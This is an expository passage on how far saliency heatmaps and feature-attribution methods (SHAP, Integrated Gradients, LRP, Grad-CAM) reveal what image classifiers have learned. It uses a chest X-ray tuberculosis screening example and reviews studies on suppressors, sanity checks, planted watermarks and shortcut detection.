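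A feature's association with the label is different from its influence on the model's score. A feature is associated with tuberculosis if the disease is more common, or less common, among images that have the feature than among those that don't. Anyone with the labelled images can check this by counting, without running the model. A hospital's style of marker can be associated with tuberculosis in the training data and also influence the score, even though the marker doesn't cause the disease. A feature can also be associated with the label without influencing the score, if the model ignores it.

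Confusing influence with association can change the attribution scores themselves. To compute the contribution of one feature, SHAP has to fill in values for the features it leaves out. Suppose that the shadow and the marker always appear together, in half of all films, and that the model uses only the shadow, so $f(a, b) = a$ with $a$ for the shadow and $b$ for the marker. A film with both scores 1, and the average score is 0.5. The software can fill in the missing feature in two ways:

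- The observational version uses the values that usually accompany the known feature. Learning that the marker is present then raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, just as learning about the shadow does. Each feature gets an attribution of 0.25.
- The interventional version ignores what usually goes together and draws the missing feature from the data as a whole. Setting the marker leaves the expected score at 0.5, so the marker gets 0 and the shadow gets 0.5.

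Changing the marker would never change this model's output, so only the interventional version matches causal influence, which is why Janzing and colleagues argue for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers welcome credit for a feature the model doesn't use, since that feature may be a proxy for one it does use. The interventional version breaks the links between features, which is how Kernel SHAP ends up with unrealistic images. It also represents only direct effects, according to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which proposes building the causal relations between real-world features into the calculation. That would help where someone knows those relations, but hardly anyone knows them for the pixels of a chest X-ray.

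### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is necessary for an output if removing that region alone makes the output disappear. It is sufficient if the output survives when nothing but that region remains. Model scores change by degrees, so Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, express both properties as fractions of the original probability $p(x)$:

$$N_r = \frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r)}{p(x)}, \qquad S_r = \frac{p(\text{only } r)}{p(x)}$$

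When the technician covered the red patch in the woman's X-ray, the model's score fell from 0.71 to 0.20, so the patch's necessity was 0.72. If a picture of the patch alone scored 0.64, the patch's sufficiency would be 0.90.

Xuan and colleagues use these quantities to draw separate heatmaps for necessity and sufficiency. In a photograph that a network labelled "dog sled", the sled was necessary and the dog sufficient. If necessity and sufficiency are all-or-nothing, these results conflict unless the background lowers the probability of "dog sled", because removing the sled leaves the dog, which should keep the probability high. However, the maps show only degrees of necessity and sufficiency, and the method removes regions with soft-edged masks, so a "removed" sled may still be partly visible.

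### One map for opposite models

Most heatmaps have a single colour scale and do not distinguish necessity from sufficiency. In the woman's X-ray, let $a$ equal 1 if one region shows the shadow and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be defined the same way for the marker in a second region. Both features are present, so the input is (1, 1). The reference has neither, so it is (0, 0).

In one model, $f = \min(1, a + b)$, either feature is enough for a high score. Integrated Gradients follows the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient for $a$ is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, where the score stays at 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so each region gets 0.5. The Shapley value of $a$ is also 0.5, because adding $a$ raises the score by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second.

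In another model, $f = ab$, a high score requires both features. The gradient for $a$ equals $b$, which grows steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so its average is again 0.5. Adding $a$ first now changes nothing and adding it second raises the score by 1, so its Shapley value is also 0.5. A third model, which averages the two features, gives the same attributions.

| | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $ab$ | $(a+b)/2$ |
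|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients for $a$ and $b$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values for $a$ and $b$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fall in score when one region is removed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score when only one region is kept | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three heatmaps show two patches of equal colour. In the first model either region is sufficient on its own, but in the second both are necessary.

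Refining the algorithm would not fix this. Completeness requires the two attributions to sum to 1, and the two regions play identical roles, so any complete method that treats identical roles alike must assign 0.5 to each.

The two models produce opposite errors in the screening programme. If either feature is enough for a high score, everyone whose film has that marker gets one, including people with clear lungs. If the model needs both, a patient with the same shadow but a different clinic's marker gets a low score and goes home with an untreated infection. The officer can't tell from the map which error to expect.

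The plain gradient does distinguish the two models here. At (1, 1), it is 0 for both regions in the first model and 1 for both in the second. But a gradient of 0 for both regions could also come from a model that ignores them. Determining how the score depends on the two regions requires four scores: with neither region, with each one alone, and with both. With ten regions, it requires a score for each of 1,024 combinations.

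### Suppressors

A region can have causal influence on the score and still carry no information about the person's health. Suppose $x_1$ is the brightness of a patch of lung. It is the sum of a signal $z$, which is 1 for people with the disease and −1 for people without it, and noise $\eta$ from the exposure of the film. Suppose also that $x_2$ is the brightness of a strip of film beside the body, which shows only the exposure:

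$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

On a film with an exposure of 3, a person with the disease has $x_1 = 4$ and a person without it has $x_1 = 2$. A model that only checked whether $x_1$ was above 0 would classify both as ill. Subtracting $x_2$ first gives 1 and −1, so the same check classifies both people correctly. The strip alone is useless for diagnosis because exposure is the same for sick and healthy people. A suppressor is a feature like $x_2$ that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

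In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. A good model may still need age, because normal blood pressure rises with age. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the subject could be suppressors in photographs.

Whether the model "uses" the strip depends on what someone changes. If the radiographer turns up the exposure, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the score stays the same. If a technician brightens only the strip in the image file, the score falls by as much as the strip brightens. So the strip has causal influence on the output, although the exposure that determines its brightness has none. Haufe and colleagues take such cases as a reason to doubt that phrases like "using a feature" have a clear meaning.

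The usual methods give suppressors a high score. With a reference of 0, Integrated Gradients assigns 4 to the lung and −3 to the strip in the film of the person with the disease. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed a more general case, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. They showed mathematically that the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and the standard form of LRP all assign importance to the suppressor.

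Looking only at the highest scores does not rule out suppressors. In one illustration, Wilming and colleagues use a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5. With these values, the best possible classifier under their formula has a weight of 0.70 on the informative feature and −0.71 on the suppressor. They also mention settings in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large. A test that removes features and records the loss of accuracy does not expose suppressors either, because removing one also makes the model less accurate.

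Some methods give the suppressor exactly 0. One, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together across the data. In the example above, the output is $z$ and the strip is $\eta$, which are unrelated, so the strip gets 0. All the methods that passed this test use statistics of the training data as well as the model.

These derivations cover a linear model with two features, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found that many popular methods do poorly when suppressors are present, but its benchmark was also linear. This work shows that a red region on a chest X-ray need not have any association with the disease, but it doesn't show how much of the red on a real X-ray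 comes from suppressors.

### Whether a heatmap should mark suppressors

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is associated with the label, a requirement they call the statistical association property. They reason from how people use explanations. A doctor compares the marked regions with what she knows about the disease, a regulator checks whether sex or race affects decisions, and a researcher looks for new signs of an illness. Each of them takes "important" to mean "related to the outcome". If a method also marks suppressors, the doctor may reject a good model because it marks a strip of empty film. The regulator may object to a hiring model because it has a weight on sex, even though that weight removes the effect of sex from another feature.

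An auditor of the model can reply that she wants the heatmap to show the strip. Suppose the screening programme buys new vans whose software blacks out everything beside the body. The strip now always reads 0, so the model no longer subtracts the exposure. A healthy person on a film with an exposure of 3 used to score −1 but now scores $2 - 0 = 2$ and gets a recall letter. A heatmap that left the strip uncoloured because exposure has nothing to do with tuberculosis would have hidden this weakness.

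Researchers have had much the same argument about the two versions of SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the interventional version as "true to the model", because it credits only features the model uses, and the observational version as "true to the data", because it accounts for correlations among the inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to that paper's preference for being true to the model in most applications. It argues that this preference separates the model from the setting where people use it, which is particularly unhelpful for judging the model's effect on real populations.

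The auditor seems to be right about the dependence claim, and Haufe and colleagues about the evidence claim. A map that omits the strip is wrong if it is meant to show what would change the score, but a map that highlights the strip is misleading if it is meant to show what carries information about a person's lungs. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators at once.

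They also describe their property as only a minimum requirement. The hospital's marker satisfies it in the training data but is still a shortcut. An attribution score computed from the model alone doesn't establish the association. It can provide evidence only about causal influence, and the two-region example shows that even this evidence can be poor.

### An impossibility theorem

The functions in that example were made up, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result. It concerns what a user can infer from attribution scores about the model's local behaviour, meaning how the model's output changes when one feature of this image changes a little and the rest stay fixed. A person who suspects that a model uses a watermark needs to know whether the output changes at all, and a person who wants a different outcome needs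 to know whether it goes up or down. The theorem rests on the following premises.

1. Completeness. The attribution scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $f(x')$ is an average if there are several reference images.
2. Linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
3. A reference some distance away. At least some reference values lie outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about. A black reference image satisfies this for any pixel that isn't already close to black.
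4. A rich model class. The model could be any member of a class that includes functions with whatever behaviour one likes inside the small range and straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.
5. A test. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some rule to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "the score doesn't respond" and "the score rises". Sensitivity is the probability that the rule reports a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none. Each counts at its lowest value over all the models in the class that behave in the stated way.

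Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. For every such method, and for every rule the user might apply, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing already achieves this. A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and a rule that always reports a response has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Without further assumptions about the model, no rule based on attribution scores is guaranteed to do better.

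For example, suppose a model's only input is one pixel, with a brightness of 0.8 and a reference brightness of 0. Completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be $f(0.8) - f(0)$. Three models could all return 0.5 at a brightness of 0.8 and 0 at a brightness of 0, even if between 0.7 and 0.9 the first stays flat, the second rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the third falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The attribution is 0.5 for all three, so it can't help the user choose among them.

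The converse problem is just as easy to produce. If the flat model also returned 0.5 for a black pixel, its attribution would be 0, and if it returned 1 there, the attribution would be −0.5, although its behaviour near 0.8 would be unchanged in both cases. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can build a model by adding such functions.

This rules out some common readings of the scores. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of 0 does not imply that the output does not depend on the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values close to 0 that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, which the theorem does not support.

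The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a reference. The plain gradient answers the local question correctly if the changes are small enough. LIME and SmoothGrad also fall outside the theorem, as does Grad-CAM in most networks, because its values do not sum to a difference in model scores. Falling outside the theorem is not evidence that these methods are reliable.

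It also does not cover large changes. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a complete and linear method returns exactly the effect of replacing a feature with its reference value. If an officer asks how blacking out the shadow would change such a model's output, Integrated Gradients with a black reference would give the right answer. For large changes, errors come from interactions between regions, as in $\min(1, a+b)$ and $ab$.

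### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks they had trained in the ordinary way. They used five sets of tabular data, for tasks such as credit approval and predicting the age of abalone, and three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The image networks reached average accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80% respectively.

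For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples. To find the true local behaviour, they made 20 copies of the example for each feature, shifted that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They used these outputs to determine whether increasing the feature raised the output on average, and whether the output varied more with the feature than it did in 80% of comparison cases. Finally, they tested how well each of 40 thresholds on the attribution score predicted the answers.

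SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some, but not all, of the tabular tasks. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simpler, which makes the gradient a better guide to how the output changes a little further from the input.

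The image experiments treated single pixels as features, tested ten per image, and changed them only slightly. An officer reading a heatmap wants to know what would happen if a shadow covering hundreds of pixels were removed. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments did not test groups. They are good evidence against reading fine detail into a heatmap, but weaker evidence about large regions.

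### Whether the result only concerns worst cases

The theorem is about how each rule performs on the model where it does worst. A critic could object that this proves little, because a single contrived model can give a method a bad result, and training may never produce that model. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that statistical tests always work this way. A test with a 5% error rate must stay within that rate in every situation its null hypothesis allows, including unlikely ones.

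They also give an average-case result for models of the form $f(x) = a x^n - x$, where $n$ is fixed at 2 or more and $a$ is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. For $x = 1$ and certain references, they calculate that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, if $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and the reference is $+0.87$ or $-0.87$ with equal probability, the attribution at $x = 1$ is about −0.75, although raising $x$ slightly would raise the score.

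This result is narrower than its formal statement, which omits the proof's assumption that the reference values average 0. With $n = 2$ and a single reference value of 0.9, the stated conditions still hold, but the sign is wrong for only about 1% of the models. A reference this close to the actual value makes the attribution behave much like a gradient. How often the sign is wrong therefore depends heavily on the reference, and the black or average images used as references are usually far from the image being explained.

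The experiments are the better answer to the critic, because the methods did badly even on networks that nobody had contrived. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which proponents often present as reasons to trust a method, guarantee nothing about a model's local behaviour. It can't establish that a particular X-ray model's heatmaps are uninformative, but anyone who claims that a heatmap reveals the model's local behaviour needs a further argument about the model, or a test of it.

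### Querying the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to run the model many times. To find out whether the score responds to a group of pixels, the user creates $n$ copies of the image with random small changes to those pixels and checks whether the score moves in any of them. If the model really ignores the pixels, the test never raises a false alarm. If the model responds to them, the probability of detecting it is at least

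$$1 - \left( 1 - \left( \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta} \right)^{p} \right)^{n}$$

Here $p$ is the number of pixels, $\delta$ is the largest change to each pixel, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest response the user cares about, and $L$ limits how steeply the score can change. With $L = 1$, pixel changes of up to 5% and responses of at least 1%, the inner fraction is 0.4. For one pixel, five queries give a detection probability of 92%. Reaching 90% takes about 22,000 queries for ten pixels (Bilodeau and colleagues round this to 20,000) and about 210 million for twenty.

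The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and a further theorem shows that no method that works for every such model can do much better. These are also worst-case figures, so a model with a simpler structure may need far fewer queries, but nobody can check a whole X-ray pixel by pixel this way.

The test takes little computation when the user picks a specific feature and changes all of it at once. Replacing the R on the woman's film with another clinic's R alters hundreds of pixels, but testing the change takes only two runs of the model. Repeating the test on a few hundred films would show whether the effect is general. Someone has to suspect the marker before running this test, and a red patch over the R is a good reason to suspect it.

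## Whether a heatmap reflects what the model learned

A red patch over the letter R is a reason to suspect the marker only if the patch depends on what the model learned. Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers removes any information about tuberculosis, so the heatmap should change. If it stays the same, it can't be evidence of anything the model learned. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this check the bare minimum for an explanation method.

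### Destroying the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this condition into two tests. One destroys the weights:

1. Compute heatmaps with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmaps again.
3. Continue towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until no learned weights remain.
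4. At each step, measure how similar the new heatmaps are to the original ones.

They did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and also on smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. Randomising a single layer while leaving the others intact gave similar results.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of these images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produced the same heatmaps for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the true diagnoses, it would explain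 nothing about the relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

The researchers used several measures to compare two heatmaps. Rank correlation measures how closely the heatmaps agree on the order of the pixels by importance, and the researchers computed it using signed scores and again using absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

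### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues judged that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of weights were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because each score includes the pixel's difference from the reference image as a factor, so a white digit on black, for example, keeps its shape whatever the weights are. Random weights change only which strokes count for or against the class. If the software drops the signs,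 a viewer sees much the same digit whether or not the network was trained.

The choice of measure also affects whether Grad-CAM passes. It counted as a pass even though its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed about as high as those of guided backpropagation. Conversely, Chaszczewicz notes that some measures distinguished between heatmaps that looked very similar.

The researchers compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. The output closely resembled some of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. They showed how this can happen in a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions around it are active. In an even grey area, all the positions behave alike, so every pixel has the same gradient. At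 an edge, some positions are active and others are not, so the edge appears in the heatmap even if the filter weights are random.

Heatmaps that only trace the edges in an image are easy to mistake for explanations because the objects people care about also have edges. A doctor who sees a lesion outlined in such a heatmap may take it as confirmation that the model found the lesion.

### Objections to the tests

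Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even an untrained network can respond to it. The correct heatmap for the trained network also marks the digit, so agreement between the two heatmaps is not evidence against the method. Many of the photographs in the original tests also show one object in the centre.

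They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things than an untrained one. For one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They trained a network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Its guided backpropagation heatmaps marked the relevant photograph, while those of an untrained network marked both. The plain gradient heatmaps did the same, so both methods passed.

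Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and judged example heatmaps by eye, but their examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model at all. Results can also vary between models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), a variant of guided backpropagation failed the weight test on one of several networks that locate objects in images. A pass or fail therefore applies to a method only on the model and task tested.

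Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the measurement itself. SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the average scores in a patch of each heatmap, and the other measures how far the scores vary together:

$$s = \frac{c + 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)}{c + \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the scores in the same patch of the two heatmaps, Cov is their covariance, Var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a small constant. If one heatmap is random noise, the covariance is about 0, and so is $s$. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh random dots each time would get an almost perfect score on this test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient heatmaps do so well on it.

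They also argue that a faithful heatmap should partly survive the randomisation, because the test starts at the output and leaves the early layers intact for most of its steps. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake unmarked before and after the randomisation. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose random weights combine two equally large groups of signals, one five times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total matches it only about 6% of the time. Residual connections preserve even more of the early layers' signals. In ResNet-34, which has these connections, the scores for 1,000 classes before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

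Binder and colleagues accept that destroying the weights should change the heatmap. They would use the test only to check whether the heatmap changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes. They suggest comparing only regions that the network responds to and leaving out whatever passes through residual connections. They concede that these revisions are hard to define and would have to suit each type of network. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image model and measured similarity with absolute correlations, so the objection about signs applies there too.

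Failing the test on the model and images in question is still informative. If the tuberculosis model and a randomised copy produce the same heatmaps on chest X-rays, the officer can't learn from the heatmaps what training added. A pass shows only that the weights have some effect on the heatmap, and this effect could be little more than noise. The test requires access to the model's weights.

### The watermark study

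A comparison between a trained network and a random one is also too crude for the screening programme. The auditor wants to know whether the heatmap would differ between two competent models, one of which relies on the marker. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, created this situation with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They superimposed a translucent logo with text near the top of some pictures and trained networks in three settings:

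- In the confounded setting, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark, so it predicted the label.
- In the balanced setting, half the pictures of each animal had it, so it carried no information about the label.
- In the third setting, no picture had it.

They split the pictures into training and test sets in five ways and trained five networks on each split, for 25 networks per setting. Every network classified test pictures from all three settings. The table gives the average AUROC for each combination.

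| Training setting | Confounded test pictures | Balanced test pictures | No watermarks in test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Scores for the networks from the confounded setting fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the animal, which shows that they relied on it as a shortcut. The networks from the balanced setting did equally well on all three kinds of test picture. A heatmap that reflects what a model learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded setting than in the balanced one.

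Clark and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. For each heatmap, they computed the relative importance of the watermark (RIW):

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average of } |a_i| \text{ over the pixels of the watermark}}{\text{average of } |a_i| \text{ over the whole picture}}$$

An RIW of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the importance of an average pixel. The researchers computed the RIW for every test picture, both with and without the watermark. The averages for watermarked cat pictures were as follows.

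| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP ($\varepsilon$ rule) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP ($\alpha\beta$ rule) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the five methods gave the same pixels scores between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark therefore stood out in every setting, including the one where it carried no information. It stood out most for the networks trained on images without watermarks. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave the watermark about as much importance as several of the methods did.

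The researchers also calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that a factor accounts for. Whether the test picture had the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while the network's setting (confounded or balanced) accounted for 2% or 3%. They concluded that salience, meaning how much something stands out through brightness or contrast, affects attribution more than what the model has learned.

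Reversing the brightness code gave further evidence. The researchers trained new networks on files in which 0 meant white and 1 meant black, instead of the reverse. This changes the numbers but not the picture, and the networks were as accurate as before. With Gradient SHAP and the $\varepsilon$ rule, the watermark now lowered the importance of its pixels in all three settings. With Integrated Gradients, it did so in the confounded and balanced settings. These methods roughly multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, and the bright watermark now had values close to 0. Deconvolution and the $\alpha\beta$ rule still gave the watermark extra importance.

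In a second experiment, the researchers took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, then darkened half the animal photographs and brightened half the vehicle photographs. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel in brighter pictures, whichever setting the network was trained in.

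### How far the watermark result reaches

The figure of 2% or 3% makes the methods look worse than they are because it includes test pictures without the watermark, where a heatmap had little to mark. The published averages and standard errors imply that among watermarked pictures alone, the training setting accounts for roughly 9% to 19% of the variation, which is still a weak signal. On cat pictures, the increase in RIW from the watermark was 72% to 88% as large in the balanced networks as in the confounded ones. An auditor with one model and one heatmap could hardly tell whether the network was balanced or confounded.

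The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores. In the weight tests, the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores changed when the absolute values didn't. A signed heatmap might show the watermark as evidence for "dog" in the confounded networks and as mixed evidence in the balanced ones, but we can't tell from this study. The result still applies to the many heatmaps that show only how important a region is.

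A heatmap that highlights the watermark can also be correct. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced test pictures, so the unfamiliar watermark influenced their scores, and a heatmap of causal influence should highlight it to some degree. The balanced networks are the better test because the watermark barely affected their accuracy. But even they may have used it as a suppressor, to cancel its effect on the rest of the picture.

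The study used only small convolutional networks and ran the five methods on standard settings. It didn't include Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME. Clark and colleagues kept the standard settings because an auditor normally doesn't know the right answer and so can't tune a method towards it. They acknowledge that the cats and dogs may have received as much importance as the watermark in some pictures, since they didn't control that part of the image.

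### Shortcuts the viewer does not know about

An auditor usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The model for hand X-rays estimated the patient's stage of development, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every image from before puberty. Other shortcuts were a pair of stripes and a slight blur of the background.

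To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the tag to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the tag's class. They classed a model as a shortcut model if it switched in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it switched in less than 10% for every planted signal. They then used SSIM to compare the models' heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. As a rule of thumb, they treated values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

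For the hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the shortcut model, and someone who already suspected the tag would have seen it highlighted. But they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the normal model, which ignored the tag. For the dog photographs, plain gradient heatmaps came closer to the ideal when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). None of the methods revealed the blur well.

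The researchers also simulated an auditor who has only images without the tag, and compared the shortcut model's heatmaps with those of the normal model. For three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the heatmaps did differ. But an auditor with a single model has nothing to compare it with, and a heatmap of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its approach also compares models with and without the shortcut, and a public body that buys one finished product rarely has a version without it.

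In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a model themselves. One group knew about possible shortcuts and the other didn't. In both groups, the median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and used a method called TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV tests how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

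### The horse pictures

The best-known success for heatmaps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). On a public collection of 9,963 photographs, the researchers compared a deep neural network with a model that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patterns in an image. Both models recognised horses well.

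LRP heatmaps for the neural network marked the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, they marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Nobody had noticed that these tags were distinctive to horse pictures. The researchers cut out the tag. This considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's classification changed from "car" to "horse".

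Clark and colleagues argue that this discovery may have owed more to the tag's salience than to LRP's ability to reveal what a model had learned. Their own balanced networks show that heatmaps can highlight a watermark that isn't a shortcut, so the heatmap alone would have been weak evidence. But salience doesn't easily explain why the neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider on pictures with the same tag. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the two models are very different and LRP works differently on each. The proof that the model used the tag comes from cutting and pasting it, and would hold even if the heatmap had highlighted the corner for the wrong reason.

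The case also shows that heatmaps can help people discover a shortcut they didn't know about. Unlike the simulated auditor, Lapuschkin and colleagues had many images with the tag, which was visible and always in a similar place. They also had a second model whose heatmaps looked different. An officer who sees one X-ray at a time has none of these advantages.

Even experts can miss a shortcut when they examine heatmaps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in the collection by hand and found no problem with the neural network. They then used software to group similar heatmaps across the whole collection. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the borders of the image, where the researchers had added padding to make the pictures square. Aeroplane pictures mostly have plain blue sky at their edges, so their padding looked different from that of other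 classes. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output.

We can't tell from these successes how often a bright region in a heatmap is misleading, because a published case normally begins with a region that turned out to matter. In the experiments with planted tags and watermarks, heatmaps also marked the planted feature in models that did not rely on it. The R on the woman's film is bright and has sharp edges, so several of these methods would probably mark it whether or not the model uses it.

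## Testing a heatmap by removing pixels

The most common way to test a heatmap's faithfulness is to remove the regions it marks and run the model again. Occlusion also removes regions and reruns the model, but it does so to build a heatmap rather than to check one produced by another method.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test on one image has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by attribution score, highest first.
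2. Replace the top few per cent with a filler such as black, and record the model's score for the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the score against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the heatmap is faithful, the score falls early and the area is small. Suppose a technician tests a heatmap in steps of 25%, then repeats the test with the pixels in random order:

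| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

With $s_0$ to $s_4$ for the five scores, the area is

$$A = 0.25 \left( \frac{s_0 + s_4}{2} + s_1 + s_2 + s_3 \right)$$

For the heatmap order this gives $0.25 \times (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.325$, and for the random order $0.25 \times (0.5 + 1.7) = 0.55$. Both curves start with the full image and end with the blank one, so the difference comes entirely from the order of removal. An area is hard to interpret without this comparison, because if the model had given the full image a score of only 0.3, even a useless heatmap would probably have had a small area.

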